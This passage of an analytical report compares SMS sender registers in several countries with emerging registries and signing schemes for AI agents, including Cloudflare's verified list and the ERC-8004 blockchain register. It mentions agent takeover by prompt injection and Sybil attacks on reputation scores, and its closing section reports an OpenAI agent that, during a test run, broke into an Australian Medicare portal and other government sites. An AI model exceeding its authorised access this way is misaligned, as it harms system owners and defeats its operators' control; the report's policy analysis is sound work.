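No public figures show how often fraudulent texts come from approved senders, either through stolen accounts or through false registrations. In the week of the breach, the US Short Code Registry, the industry non-profit that manages short codes, warned messaging platforms that it had seen "a notable increase" in attempted account takeovers, but it gave no number. NBC News called successful takeovers of a legitimate bulk-texting service extremely rare, which could be true even while attempts are rising. Singapore's registry acknowledges hijacked accounts but does not count them, and the FTC's totals do not separate registered senders from unregistered ones.

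Message volumes would not reveal the problem either. If the intruder sent 300,000 texts through Mobile Commons, they would make up about one in 64,000 of the 19.2 billion automated texts sent in December 2023. Dozens of such breaches could happen without noticeably changing the total. Customers' spam reports would be a better measure, but only if the phone companies matched them against the lists of approved numbers and separated scams from unwanted marketing.

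### Whether approval makes an account worth stealing

Approval may make fraud worse in one respect. Once phone companies block unregistered senders, a fraudster who wants to text strangers in bulk has more reason to break into an approved account, which can send faster and gets past filters that would stop anyone else. Registration also pushes small organisations to send through providers that can handle the paperwork, so one administrator's login may open many approved accounts, as it did at Mobile Commons.

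Part of a stolen account's value doesn't depend on approval. New York's subscribers trusted its number because they had signed up for the alerts and received genuine ones, and probably few of them had heard of the Short Code Registry. The intruder would have had the same subscriber list and the same trust without any registry. Approval helped only by getting the messages delivered.

The usual reply is that a registry makes it quicker to find and shut down a bad sender. The number of people a fraudster reaches depends on both effects:

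people reached = texts sent per hour × hours before shutdown × share that gets past the filters

In an invented example, a thief sends 40,000 scam texts an hour. Without a registry, filters let through 20% of them, and tracing and closing the account takes three days, so 576,000 people receive the scam. With a registry, 95% get through, but the account is closed after four hours, so 152,000 people receive it. The registry reduces the harm as long as shutdown takes less than about 15 hours. If people are five times as likely to believe a text from an approved number, that limit drops to about three hours, and the four-hour breach with a registry would do about a third more damage than the three-day breach without one.

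The speed of shutdown therefore matters most, and registration contributes less to it than its supporters suggest. Michigan Public (2025) reported that The Campaign Registry does not monitor or block campaigns itself. Phone companies and regulators use its records when they decide to act. In the Mobile Commons breach, everyone could tell at once whose numbers had sent the scam, but only the provider could find the stolen login, and its first attempt to fix the problem apparently failed. A registry would save more time against a fraudster who had opened several accounts under one identity, because a phone company could look up and close all of them together.

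AI agents present the same problem. If a website lets listed agents past its bot defences, attackers have a reason to take one over, by prompt injection or by stealing a login. There would also be less time to stop the abuse, because an agent can make a purchase or delete a file within seconds, and closing its account afterwards does not reverse the purchase or restore the file.

A better defence of registration is that stealing an approved account is harder than forging a sender's name. Before Singapore's register, a fraudster could put a bank's name on a text for almost nothing. Afterwards the fraudster had to break into the bank's or its provider's account, or send from an ordinary number without the name. Each stolen account became more valuable, but SMS scams fell by about four-fifths between 2021 and 2025. Filters and policing account for part of that, but if thieves had replaced forged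 names with stolen accounts, cases should have stayed much higher. This defence is weaker for the United States, where businesses text from numbers and forging a name was never the main problem.

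## Australia and Ireland: new registers and what they ask of small organisations

Australian businesses, like those in Singapore, send texts under names that fraudsters forge. Since 1 July 2026, Australian phone companies have had to replace every unregistered sender ID with "Unverified", and phones collect those texts in a single thread. Texts from ordinary phone numbers look the same as before. A company that carries texts can face a court penalty of up to A$250,000 for each breach. The only consequence for a business that never registers is the label.

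Australia first ran a voluntary pilot, which covered only 71 sender names at the end of 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's annual report on scam losses, *Targeting scams* (2026). In December 2024 the government announced that registration would be compulsory. Its impact analysis estimated benefits of A$192 million to consumers, in money and time saved, and A$65 million to organisations that use sender names, according to the Office of Impact Analysis, which reviews such estimates. Australians reported losing A$14.0 million to text scams in 2024, so the consumer figure is nearly 14 times a year's reported losses. Many victims never report, and the estimate may cover several years, but it clearly depends more on assumptions than on recorded harm.

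### What an applicant has to prove

A business normally applies through its phone company or messaging provider, using its Australian Business Number (ABN). The provider checks that the business has a legitimate reason to use the name. The regulator, ACMA, then checks the organisation and the person applying, according to its *Register a sender ID if you have an ABN*. ACMA emails the applicant a link, and the applicant signs in with myID, the government's digital identity app, to confirm the application.

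The applicant's email address must be one that the Australian Business Register already lists for the organisation. Like the emailed PIN in the United States, this keeps out impostors who have only public details. It also holds up an honest firm until someone corrects an out-of-date entry, such as one that still lists a former bookkeeper's address. The regulator approves most applications within 24 hours, according to ACMA's *Frequently asked questions*, although a rush of applicants has slowed some reviews.

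A sender ID must match the organisation's registered business name, company name, trademark or domain name, or be a recognisable short form of it. A domain name is the weakest proof because anyone can buy one, although the regulator refuses misleading names. Several organisations may share a sender ID if each has a claim to it (ACMA, *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name*). Two practices called "City Dental" therefore don't have to compete to register the name first, as they would in Singapore, but a patient who sees it can't be sure which practice sent the message.

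Trading names do not count as proof, so the messaging provider SMS Broadcast warns its customers that a shop run by a family trust under an unregistered trading name may have its application rejected. The Pharmacy Guild of Australia's guide for pharmacy owners, *SMS Sender ID Registration*, sets out nine steps for registering. The Australian government, unlike Singapore's, does not yet charge a fee, but it plans to consult on fees later.

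### Groups without a business number

After a first round of consultation, the regulator added a way for organisations without an Australian Business Number (ABN) to register a sender ID, according to ACMA's *Explanatory Statement, Telecommunications (SMS Sender ID Register) Industry Standard 2025* (2025). A school or community group without an ABN must use a "certified" provider, which verifies the group. The group must show that a governing body, regulator or accreditation authority recognises it, and its representative must prove their own identity (ACMA's *Register a sender ID if you don't have an ABN*). If its current provider is neither certified nor the partner of a certified one, the group must find another.

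Mobile Message's *How to register a sender ID without an ABN* lists one certified provider's requirements, which include a website and a registration number, such as the one a state gives to an association. Sinch's *Alphanumeric Sender ID Registration for Businesses Without an ABN* lists a one-off price of A$19 for registration, so a group without an ABN may have to pay even though the register itself is free.

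### A sports club that has not heard of the rule

Weeks before the rules took effect, ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) acknowledged that some smaller organisations might not realise the rules applied to them. It named dentists, GPs, solicitors, schools and childcare centres among the likely users of sender names. Providers had to contact existing customers between 30 November 2025 and the end of June, but a volunteer group that pays its provider once a year may not read the email.

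In an invented example, a junior hockey club texts 300 families under the name "HillsHockey" whenever rain closes the pitch. On the first wet Saturday in July, its message arrives under "Unverified" instead, perhaps in the same thread as a scam text demanding an unpaid road toll. The regulator has told people to be extra careful with such messages and not to click links in them. Some parents never open the thread and drive to a closed pitch.

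The club faces no fine, and it can still register because there is no closing date. If it has an ABN and a current email address on the business register, it might have its name back within days. If that register still lists a treasurer who left in 2019, the club must correct the entry first. If it has no ABN, it needs a certified provider and proof of recognition, perhaps from its state hockey association.

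The club could also text from a phone number instead of using its name as the sender. That requires no registration and lets parents reply. The club would lose protection against forgery, but few criminals would impersonate a junior hockey club, so this is probably the sensible choice for most clubs its size.

The risk is greater for clinics. MedicalDirector's *Clinical Updates*, a notice from a medical software supplier, explains that appointment reminders that patients can reply to already come from a mobile number, so the rule does not apply to them. One-way messages, such as recalls and notices about test results, use a sender name and need registration. An unregistered practice could see its reminders arriving normally and not notice that patients were ignoring its recalls.

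Some software companies have registered their own names instead. Personify Care, which sends messages for healthcare providers, tells patients that they may temporarily see "Personify" in place of their clinic's name. The label correctly identifies the sender, but patients may never have heard of their clinic's supplier. The doctors' college still broadly welcomed the register. Rob Hosking, who chairs its technology committee, told newsGP in *Sender ID registration deadline nears* that the register would reduce the risk of patients ignoring practices' texts as spam.

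### How many have registered

ACMA (2026) reported that 2,761 organisations had registered 3,648 names by the end of March 2026, four months after registration opened. By June the total had passed 17,000, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). In late November the regulator's main page on the register had no newer count.

Ireland's experience suggests that many Australian senders had not registered by 1 July. In June, a month before Irish phone companies began labelling unregistered names, the Irish register held just over 7,000 names, according to RTÉ's *ComReg pre-registers over 7,000 Sender IDs to prevent scam texts*. By 20 August 2026 it held 21,569 names belonging to 15,923 owners, according to the *SMS Sender ID Registry* of ComReg, Ireland's telecoms regulator. Owners therefore registered about two-thirds of those names after the June count.

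Ireland also has more registered names than Australia had in June, although it has only about a fifth of the population. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a global airline or bank needs a name in small countries as well as large ones. Even so, Australia's 17,000 looks low. The missing senders were probably smaller than the early registrants ACMA (2026) named, which included Australia Post, the supermarket chain Coles and the tax office.

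### Ireland's stricter label

Irish phone companies have labelled texts from unregistered sender names "Likely Scam" since 3 July 2025, and ComReg planned to have them blocked from 3 October. Two weeks before that date, ComReg postponed blocking because some companies still had technical faults. As of August 2026, it had not set a new date. It also acknowledged that some registered names were getting the label, and that a newly registered name might get it until every provider had activated the name.

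In Commsrisk's *How a Sailing Club Hacked Ireland’s SMS Sender ID Registry*, Marie Casey, who works for a company that sells fraud detection to phone companies, describes what happened at Clontarf Yacht and Boat Club in Dublin. The club texts members the opening hours of its bar, which change with the tides. Casey could have registered the club's name before the deadline but waited to see whether anyone else would, and nobody did. When the label appeared, some members thought hackers had broken in, and others warned each other not to open the club's messages.

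Casey then reached a question on the online form about which messaging provider carried the club's texts. The form listed 95 possible providers, and the software company that had sold the club its texting service did not answer the club's messages. Casey got past the question without identifying the right provider. ComReg temporarily approved the club and warned it to name its actual provider. By April 2026 the texts were labelled "Likely Scam" again, and the club had moved its members to 20 WhatsApp groups.

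The club had a fraud specialist among its members and still failed. In Australia, it would not have had to answer the question about its provider, because the provider starts the application. But an Australian club would also be stuck if its software company ignored its emails, unless it changed supplier or registered the name itself and then found a provider willing to send its texts.

### Should phone companies label or block?

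Australia's regulator says it is labelling unregistered names "while the register grows", to give honest organisations time to join and consumers a signal to check (ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams*). The phone companies' trade association expects them to block unregistered names eventually, and Aussie Broadband warns business customers in *What you need to know about the SMS Sender ID Register* that some companies may already do so.

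Labelling texts from unregistered senders can work like a weaker form of blocking them. Suppose 100 scam texts and 50 legitimate ones arrive under unregistered names, and recipients ignore 60% of labelled texts whatever they contain. Labelling then stops 60 scams and loses 30 legitimate messages, while blocking stops all 100 scams and loses all 50 legitimate messages. Either way, two scams are stopped for each legitimate message lost. Labelling improves on that ratio only if recipients can tell the scams from the legitimate texts, which they often can. For example, a parent who knows that training is at nine will recognise a text about a flooded pitch.

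The stronger argument for labelling is that it makes mistakes visible and less harmful. When India's phone companies switched on template checking in 2021, about half of the country's business texts failed to arrive. In Ireland, faults in the same kind of system put the wrong heading on messages that people could still read. Casey mentions a man who registered for an event run by GSMA, the mobile networks' own trade body, and received a confirmation marked "Likely Scam". If the message had been blocked, he would have received nothing, and GSMA might never have learned of the mistake.

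A register's success can also make its warning labels less accurate. Casey says fraudsters in Ireland have almost entirely stopped sending texts under sender names, so a message marked "Likely Scam" is now nearly always genuine. This claim rests on messages that acquaintances showed Casey, whose employer sells protection for the routes that fraud has supposedly moved to. But the reasoning holds wherever a register drives scammers away while some honest senders have yet to register. People who learn to ignore the warning will be easier to fool if scammers return. The label "Unverified" avoids this problem because it does not imply fraud.

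### Costs and benefits in Ireland

ComReg cites an estimate by the consultancy Europe Economics that scam texts do about €115 million of measurable harm a year to Irish consumers and businesses. A register could save at most that much, and only if it also stopped scams sent from ordinary numbers. Divided among the 21,569 registered names, the harm is about €5,300 a name each year. If the register prevented a tenth of it, the benefit would be about €530 a name each year, and the register would pay for itself if registration and the phone companies' systems cost less than that per name. The main difficulty, which the average hides, is that nearly all the benefit comes from protecting banks, couriers and government offices, while registering the sailing club protects almost nobody.

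Other Irish figures are weak evidence of whether the register works. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland is 'only Anglosphere country' without SMS scam filter, warns ComReg* reports that 84% of adults have received a scam text, but that counts anyone who has ever received one, so the share would not fall even if scams stopped. The newspaper also reports more than 2 billion scam messages a year. ComReg counts only 2.3 billion texts of every kind in 2024, so the newspaper's figure can hardly refer to scam texts alone.

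ComReg itself evidently thinks a list of names is not enough. In March 2026 it began consulting on measures inside the phone networks in *Combatting Scam SMS* (2026), which has a chapter on the gap in Ireland's defences. Casey says the gap is that fraudsters now text from ordinary Irish mobile numbers, which look more convincing than a name with a warning on it. Blood donation clinics also seem to send reminders from such numbers, possibly by arrangement with the phone companies.

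### What would show that Australia's register works

Australians reported losing nearly A$18 million to text scams in 2025, up 28% from 2024, even though reports of text scams to Scamwatch, the national reporting service, fell by 62%, from 77,365 to 29,058. The National Anti-Scam Centre attributes the rise in losses to several very large cases. Only 1,603 of those who reported text scams had lost money, and they lost an average of about A$11,200 each. Text scams accounted for 5% of all losses reported to Scamwatch, so a register that blocked every text scam could prevent only that share, even if no scammers switched to other channels.

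No results had appeared on the register's main page by late November 2026. Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* lists the register among the reasons scam reports fell in the first half of 2026, but labelling began only after June.

The first figures for the second half will be hard to interpret. Text-scam reports were already falling fast, and another 62% fall would leave about 11,000 in 2026 even if the register had no effect. The Scams Prevention Framework, a law that puts wider duties on companies to prevent scams, also began on 1 July. A change in the number of texts that phone companies block wouldn't show whether the register worked either. They blocked more than 45 million scam texts in the first quarter of 2026, against an average of about 38 million a quarter in 2025, but those totals don't show whether scammers sent more or filters caught more.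 The Australian Government's *Fighting SMS impersonation scams* (2024) treats blocked texts and attempted scams as separate measures for this reason.

A better test would count scam reports separately for texts sent under a name and texts sent from a number. If monthly reports of forged names fell from 1,000 to 200 while reports of scams from numbers rose from 1,000 to 1,500 (invented figures), the register would have prevented 800 forged-name scams a month, but up to 500 of those would have moved to numbers, for a net fall of 300. Reports of scam phone calls would help show how much of the change came from the new law, because the law applies to calls and the register does not.

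Phone companies must also trace scam texts back to their source and report to the regulator each quarter on the use of sender names. If the regulator published how many of the traced scams came from registered names, Australia would be the only country in this comparison to show how often fraudsters use approved senders.

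## Lists of AI agents today: approval by Cloudflare and open registration

Registers of text-message senders work because phone companies carry every text and can look up the name on it. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is Cloudflare, which protects a large share of websites and keeps a list of bots and agents it has approved. Blockchain registers let anyone list an agent without approval. A list of approved agents is useful only if websites can verify that a request comes from a listed agent. Several companies now use a method called Web Bot Auth for this.

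### How an agent signs a request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The method uses a private key to create signatures and a linked public key that can check signatures but not create them.

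1. The operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a fixed web address.
2. The agent adds three lines to each request it sends to a website. They contain the signature, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address where the public key can be found.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
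4. If the signature is valid, the website treats the request as coming from that address and decides whether to allow, limit or block it.

The website and the operator do not need to have been in contact before. The operator can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the website recognises the operator by its address.

The IETF group working on the method had planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but it was still working from a draft in September. Cloudflare already accepts the signatures, and companies including Shopify and Visa have built versions of the method.

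### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a request proves that the signer holds the private key for a particular web address. This stops the kind of forgery that Chen and colleagues tested. It also eases the burden they described on small operators, because signing requires only a web address and some software.

The signature does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the keys are at chatgpt.com, a website can reasonably conclude that OpenAI is responsible. If they are at a domain that a stranger bought last week, the website can tell only that the same stranger is making the requests each time. Web Bot Auth therefore relies on a domain as proof, which is the weakest proof that Australia's sender register accepts.

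The signature also does not identify the person the agent is working for, and the IETF group has left that identification out of its work. The signature does not show that the sender is an AI agent either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, just as a script can log in with a person's password.

These gaps matter most when an agent spends money. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). A shop can use the signature to identify which service sent the agent, but it needs separate proof that the cardholder agreed to buy the item.

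The method also has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the published address, but a website that saved a copy will accept it until it refreshes that copy. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a website may keep its copy for a day, which is six times as long as the first intruder had on the Mobile Commons platform. Someone who captures a signed request may also be able to reuse it. Unless the operator chooses to include more, the signature covers only the website's name, so it remains valid for any page or action there until it expires.

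### How Cloudflare approves bots and agents

Cloudflare's list at first covered bots that are each run by a single company, such as search engine crawlers. In 2025 Cloudflare added "signed agents", defined in its *The age of agents* as agents that end users generally direct and whose requests carry Web Bot Auth signatures. On 1 July 2026 it merged the two groups under the name "Verified".

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly, through a signature, a published list of network addresses, or a check on the domain name behind its address. The bot must also keep to a reasonable rate of requests and obey robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what bots may fetch. It must not have been caught attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

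An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, which requires an account. The operator declares what the bot does, how it uses the content it reads, and whether anyone else can direct it. Until August 2026, a member of staff compared every application with an internal rubric, and applicants had to email Cloudflare to find out whether theirs had been reviewed. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that software now does the first checks. It looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name does not overlap with another, and tests the proof of identity, and staff see only the applications that raise a problem.

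Software can check whether a bot meets the identity requirement on the day of the application, but a new bot has no record of behaviour to check, so in practice Cloudflare checks identity first and acts on misconduct later. US phone companies do much the same, but Cloudflare also sees a large share of the bot's later traffic and can detect misconduct itself.

Cloudflare's guidance for operators lists no fee, whereas the US text-message registry charges one. Rejected applicants now see the reason and can correct and resubmit their applications. The guidance describes no appeal to anyone outside the company, and no appeal at all for a bot that Cloudflare removes. Cloudflare can remove a service if, for example, an attacker takes over its network addresses or its operator leaves security flaws unpatched. A victim of hacking can therefore lose its place on the list, as Indian businesses can lose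 the right to text when somebody misuses their sender names.

Cloudflare's current criteria set no minimum volume of traffic, but Agent Community reported that applicants previously had to reach one, and that Cloudflare removed bots whose traffic died down. The earlier rule would have hurt small operators more, because a new agent that websites were blocking would have struggled to reach any minimum.

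Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, although a website's owner can change the setting, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. Approval no longer guarantees access. Since July 2026, it has made a bot eligible for whichever categories the owner allows, such as search or agents. Under defaults that Cloudflare announced for 15 September, domains new to its service also block agents, including verified ones, on pages with advertising. A shopping assistant could therefore meet every requirement and still be unable to load a product review. These defaults protect the income a website earns from human visitors and have little to do with abuse.

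### Approving a platform with many users

Many agents run on platforms that thousands of people use, so approving the platform gives little information about each user. Cloudflare labels such a service an "intermediary". The equivalent in text messaging is a messaging provider with hundreds of clients. The Mobile Commons breach showed that one weak login at such a provider can do a lot of damage.

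Cloudflare is testing a line in each request that would name the platform's customer behind it, so that a website could block that customer alone. At first, all browsers on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, used the same signing key, but Amazon plans to give each customer a separate one. A website could then block a customer who abused it, which is as useful as tracing a text to the business that wrote it.

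Lee and Becker acknowledge that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". A company with a legal department risks little by being named in every request, but someone researching a medical condition through an agent may have good reason not to be named.

### Who is on the list, and how many websites use it

A copy of the directory made in January 2026 had more than 500 entries, according to Ecosyste.ms' *cloudflare-bot-directory* (2026). Laxman still described it as "hundreds of bots" in August, although yearly applications had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Most entries are probably crawlers and monitoring tools, because the directory's older categories include many for those tools and only one for AI assistants.

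A few companies send much of the approved traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, ranks Meta second among operators, with 17% of all requests from verified bots between July and September. The top operator must have sent at least as much, so the two together sent more than a third. By September, Anthropic's share was about 7%, and OpenAI had fallen to fifth, behind Microsoft. These shares do not prove that the list favours large companies, since they would probably send the most traffic without it. The figures also cover every kind of bot, so they do not show who runs the agents that act for individual users.

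More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, but the share that relies on its list must be smaller, because owners can change the settings and some may not use its bot controls at all. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and Akamai together cover about half of the most visited websites. Lee and Becker fairly call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", but the same reach means that a mistaken removal would seriously harm an honest operator.

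### The gatekeeper charge

Jordi Montes, a programmer who writes as Positive Blue, wrote the best-known essay attacking the list soon after Cloudflare introduced signed agents. Ingram quotes it at length in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* Montes accepts that websites need a way to identify agents but objects to one company deciding which agents are welcome, and compares this arrangement to a border checkpoint. "We need protocols, not gatekeepers," Montes writes. Montes would prefer each request to carry proof of who delegated the task, in a form that no single company controls.

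Montes built a service that lets AI agents make and accept payments, and so has an interest in the outcome. Cloudflare does too, since it helped write the signing method, keeps the list, sells the software that enforces it and runs automated services of its own. An example list in Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) has two AI crawler addresses, one for ChatGPT and one for a Cloudflare product. Applicants may therefore be asking a competitor for approval, as US messaging providers do when they register clients with the Campaign Registry, which Tata Communications owns. But Cloudflare does not charge for registration, so it lacks the Campaign Registry's incentive to add entries to collect more fees.

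Ingram adds that Cloudflare has already made at least one exceptional decision about who may use its services, when it stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the decision dangerous for a company in Cloudflare's position. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, had earlier complained that the company was becoming a "toll operator for the web" after it began blocking AI crawlers that did not pay.

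Cloudflare came closest to replying on 30 October 2025, when it proposed that anyone should be able to publish a list of agents. Each list would be a plain text file of the web addresses that host agents' public keys. A university, for example, could publish a list of research agents, and a shop could use it alongside Cloudflare's. Volunteers already share lists of troublesome network addresses this way. Operators could attach a card with a contact address and the expected rate of requests. Cloudflare publishes its own list in the same format, so websites that are not its customers can use it.

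This answers the complaint about the protocol better than the complaint about Cloudflare's power. Nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to sign requests, and a website can check signatures without buying anything from the company. But most owners of small websites will never compare lists. They will keep the default settings of the service in front of their site, which for millions of them is Cloudflare. An open format alone gives them no reason to switch, so a rival list would matter much more if Cloudflare offered it on the same settings page as its own. The company has said it is working towards letting customers use outside lists.

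The same worry came up at an IETF meeting in Montréal in November. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Mark Nottingham warned that bots build up reputation over time, which could concentrate the market. Daniel Gillmor expected the main effect to be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". He also described a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, that checks the prices an anonymous shopper sees. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices or refuse it.

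Eric Rescorla, who objected at that meeting, later proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that would let websites admit wanted bots and limit how many requests they make without linking a request to a particular sender. It would protect the price checker better than a public list would, but it would be less useful to somebody trying to find out whose agent caused harm.

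### Registers that admit anyone

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain, with no single owner who could refuse an entry. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three parts, according to Ethereum's specification.

- **The identity register** gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, its description and the addresses where other software can reach it.
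- **The reputation register** stores scores and comments from the agent's customers.
- **The validation register** is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the task after putting down a deposit, or supply a mathematical proof that the agent ran the right computation.

Nobody checks who the applicant is. Base's *Register and sign in your agent*, a guide from one of the blockchains involved, points people to a website where they can register an agent without writing code. Open registration avoids Montes's objection because no company can keep a competitor out. Protection against fraud has to come from the other two parts, the validation register and the reputation scores. When Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the system in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the validation register was not in use, so buyers had only the reputation scores to rely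 on.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and every review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents registered | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries with a valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Entries with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
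| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The total of about 173,000 agents is far larger than Cloudflare's few hundred entries, but only around 12,000 of those agents, or 7%, had a valid file and a live service. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no link to a file. A small number of people created most of the entries there, and 1% of the accounts owned 58.5% of the agents. One transaction registered 182 agents.

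Empty entries do little harm beyond making the register look popular. Fake reviews are more serious because buyers may rely on them. The estimated share of fake reviews may be somewhat too high, since the detection software could mistake automated services that check whether an agent is online for coordinated reviewers. But the reviews have little value even if the estimate is well off. Few include any evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent, and reviewers use the score field to measure different things, so average scores mean little.

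Another weakness is that ERC-8004 entries can be sold like other digital tokens. Reviews are tied to the agent's number, so they stay with the entry when it is sold. A fraudster could therefore buy an agent with a good record and use it to attract victims. In Singapore, by contrast, a registered name belongs to one organisation.

### A thousand agents that praise each other

Suppose one operator registers 1,000 agents and has each of them give a perfect score to the other 999. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the operator can avoid this rule by opening a separate account for each agent, which costs nothing. Every agent then has 999 reviews and an average of 100. An honest agent that has served 40 real customers and averages 92 looks worse on both measures. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

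At the median costs Xiong and colleagues measured, faking a reputation for all 1,000 agents would cost about $55 on Ethereum and under $3 on Base. If each agent then took one $20 order and delivered nothing, the operator would make $20,000. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer whose software turned scores directly into payments could lose any amount, because the register sets no limit on what a good score is worth.

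Text-message registers are much better protected against this attack. In Singapore, registering one name for each of 1,000 organisations would cost S$700,000 in the first year, and somebody would have to set up the organisations first. Even the cheapest US registration would cost $37,000 for 1,000 businesses. An honest operator needs to register only once, so a modest fee can be a small burden on honest applicants but a heavy one on anybody who needs many identities.

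Web Bot Auth shares some of this weakness because a signed identity is only a web address. If a website allows each address 100 requests an hour, an operator with 1,000 addresses can make 100,000. An operator can also misbehave at one address and then switch to another. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Cloudflare's review makes this harder by rejecting duplicates, but an operator whose domains look unrelated might still pass.

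Several measures could limit the damage, but each brings back some of the burdens that open registration was supposed to remove. A buyer could count only reviews from reviewers it trusts, as Ethereum's specification suggests, but somebody then has to decide which reviewers to trust. Accepting only reviews with proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because an operator can pay its own agents and get the money back.

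*AgentValve* instead limits how much trust a group of agents can receive from outside it. If an honest buyer is willing to risk $50 on one agent, and its operator then creates 1,000 others that vouch for each other, the buyer's total exposure to the group is still $50, so the extra identities bring the operator no profit. The limit would presumably also make it hard for honest new agents to get started, since nobody vouches for them yet, so it could entrench agents that are already well connected.

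### One device, one identity

Another approach is to make identities expensive again by tying each agent's identity to a physical device, as Drake (2026) proposes in *Agent Identity Registry System*. Many computers have a security chip with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and that nobody can copy. The agent proves that it has access to the chip, and the register refuses a second identity for the same device, so a thousand identities would need a thousand devices. At an assumed price of $30 for a USB security key with the same kind of protection, the attack above would cost $30,000 before the first fake review.

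The proposed register copies the system for internet domain names. One authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would sign up agents. Drake compares it to "a birth certificate office, not a police department", because it would record that an agent exists and leave judgements about its conduct to others. Unlike an entry under ERC-8004, an identity could not be transferred, so a fraudster could not buy someone else's good record.

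The idea is weakest on rented cloud computers, where agents often run. A cloud computer may have only a simulated security chip, and the company that controls the underlying machine can create as many of those as it likes. Drake therefore gives simulated chips a lower level of trust, and agents with no chip the lowest. A hobbyist with one agent on a laptop could qualify for the top level, while a start-up running thousands of short-lived copies in the cloud might be stuck near the bottom. By contrast, most of the proposals and lists examined here favour the larger operator.

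Drake submitted the draft from 1id.com, which issues such identities and so would be well placed to act as a registrar. The IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard, and the April 2026 version was valid only until 16 October. Even a working version would identify a machine, not a person. Drake designed it for software that may have no responsible human operator, so a person defrauded by a registered agent could learn which chip it used and still have nobody to sue.

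## When a known company's agent does harm: the breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Most of the lists described so far are meant to help websites identify who is behind an agent. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. Australia did not need a register to know who OpenAI was, so the case helps show what a registry would add when the operator is already well known.

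### What the agent did

During a test run, OpenAI assigned the agent to research public spending on medicines, according to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence in a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

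The agent found a weakness that let it read parts of the server without permission. It reached aggregate health statistics, file names, and some of the portal's internal files and settings. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. OpenAI said this before Australian investigators had established what happened, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said much the same.

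Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed several Australian government websites, not just the portal, without authorisation during training and evaluation. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI incidents, counts four government systems.

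### Ninety-two days

OpenAI found the breach only because a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, led it to search the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations later that month and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

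| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet found the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had the email but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI's silence therefore accounts for less than a third of the 92 days. The longest stretch came before anyone at the company had noticed.

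### Keeping the agent out

OpenAI would pass almost any identity check. It is a registered company with its own email domain, and its ChatGPT Agent was already signing requests in 2025. A registry of operators would have approved it, and a website that relied on the registry would have let its agent in.

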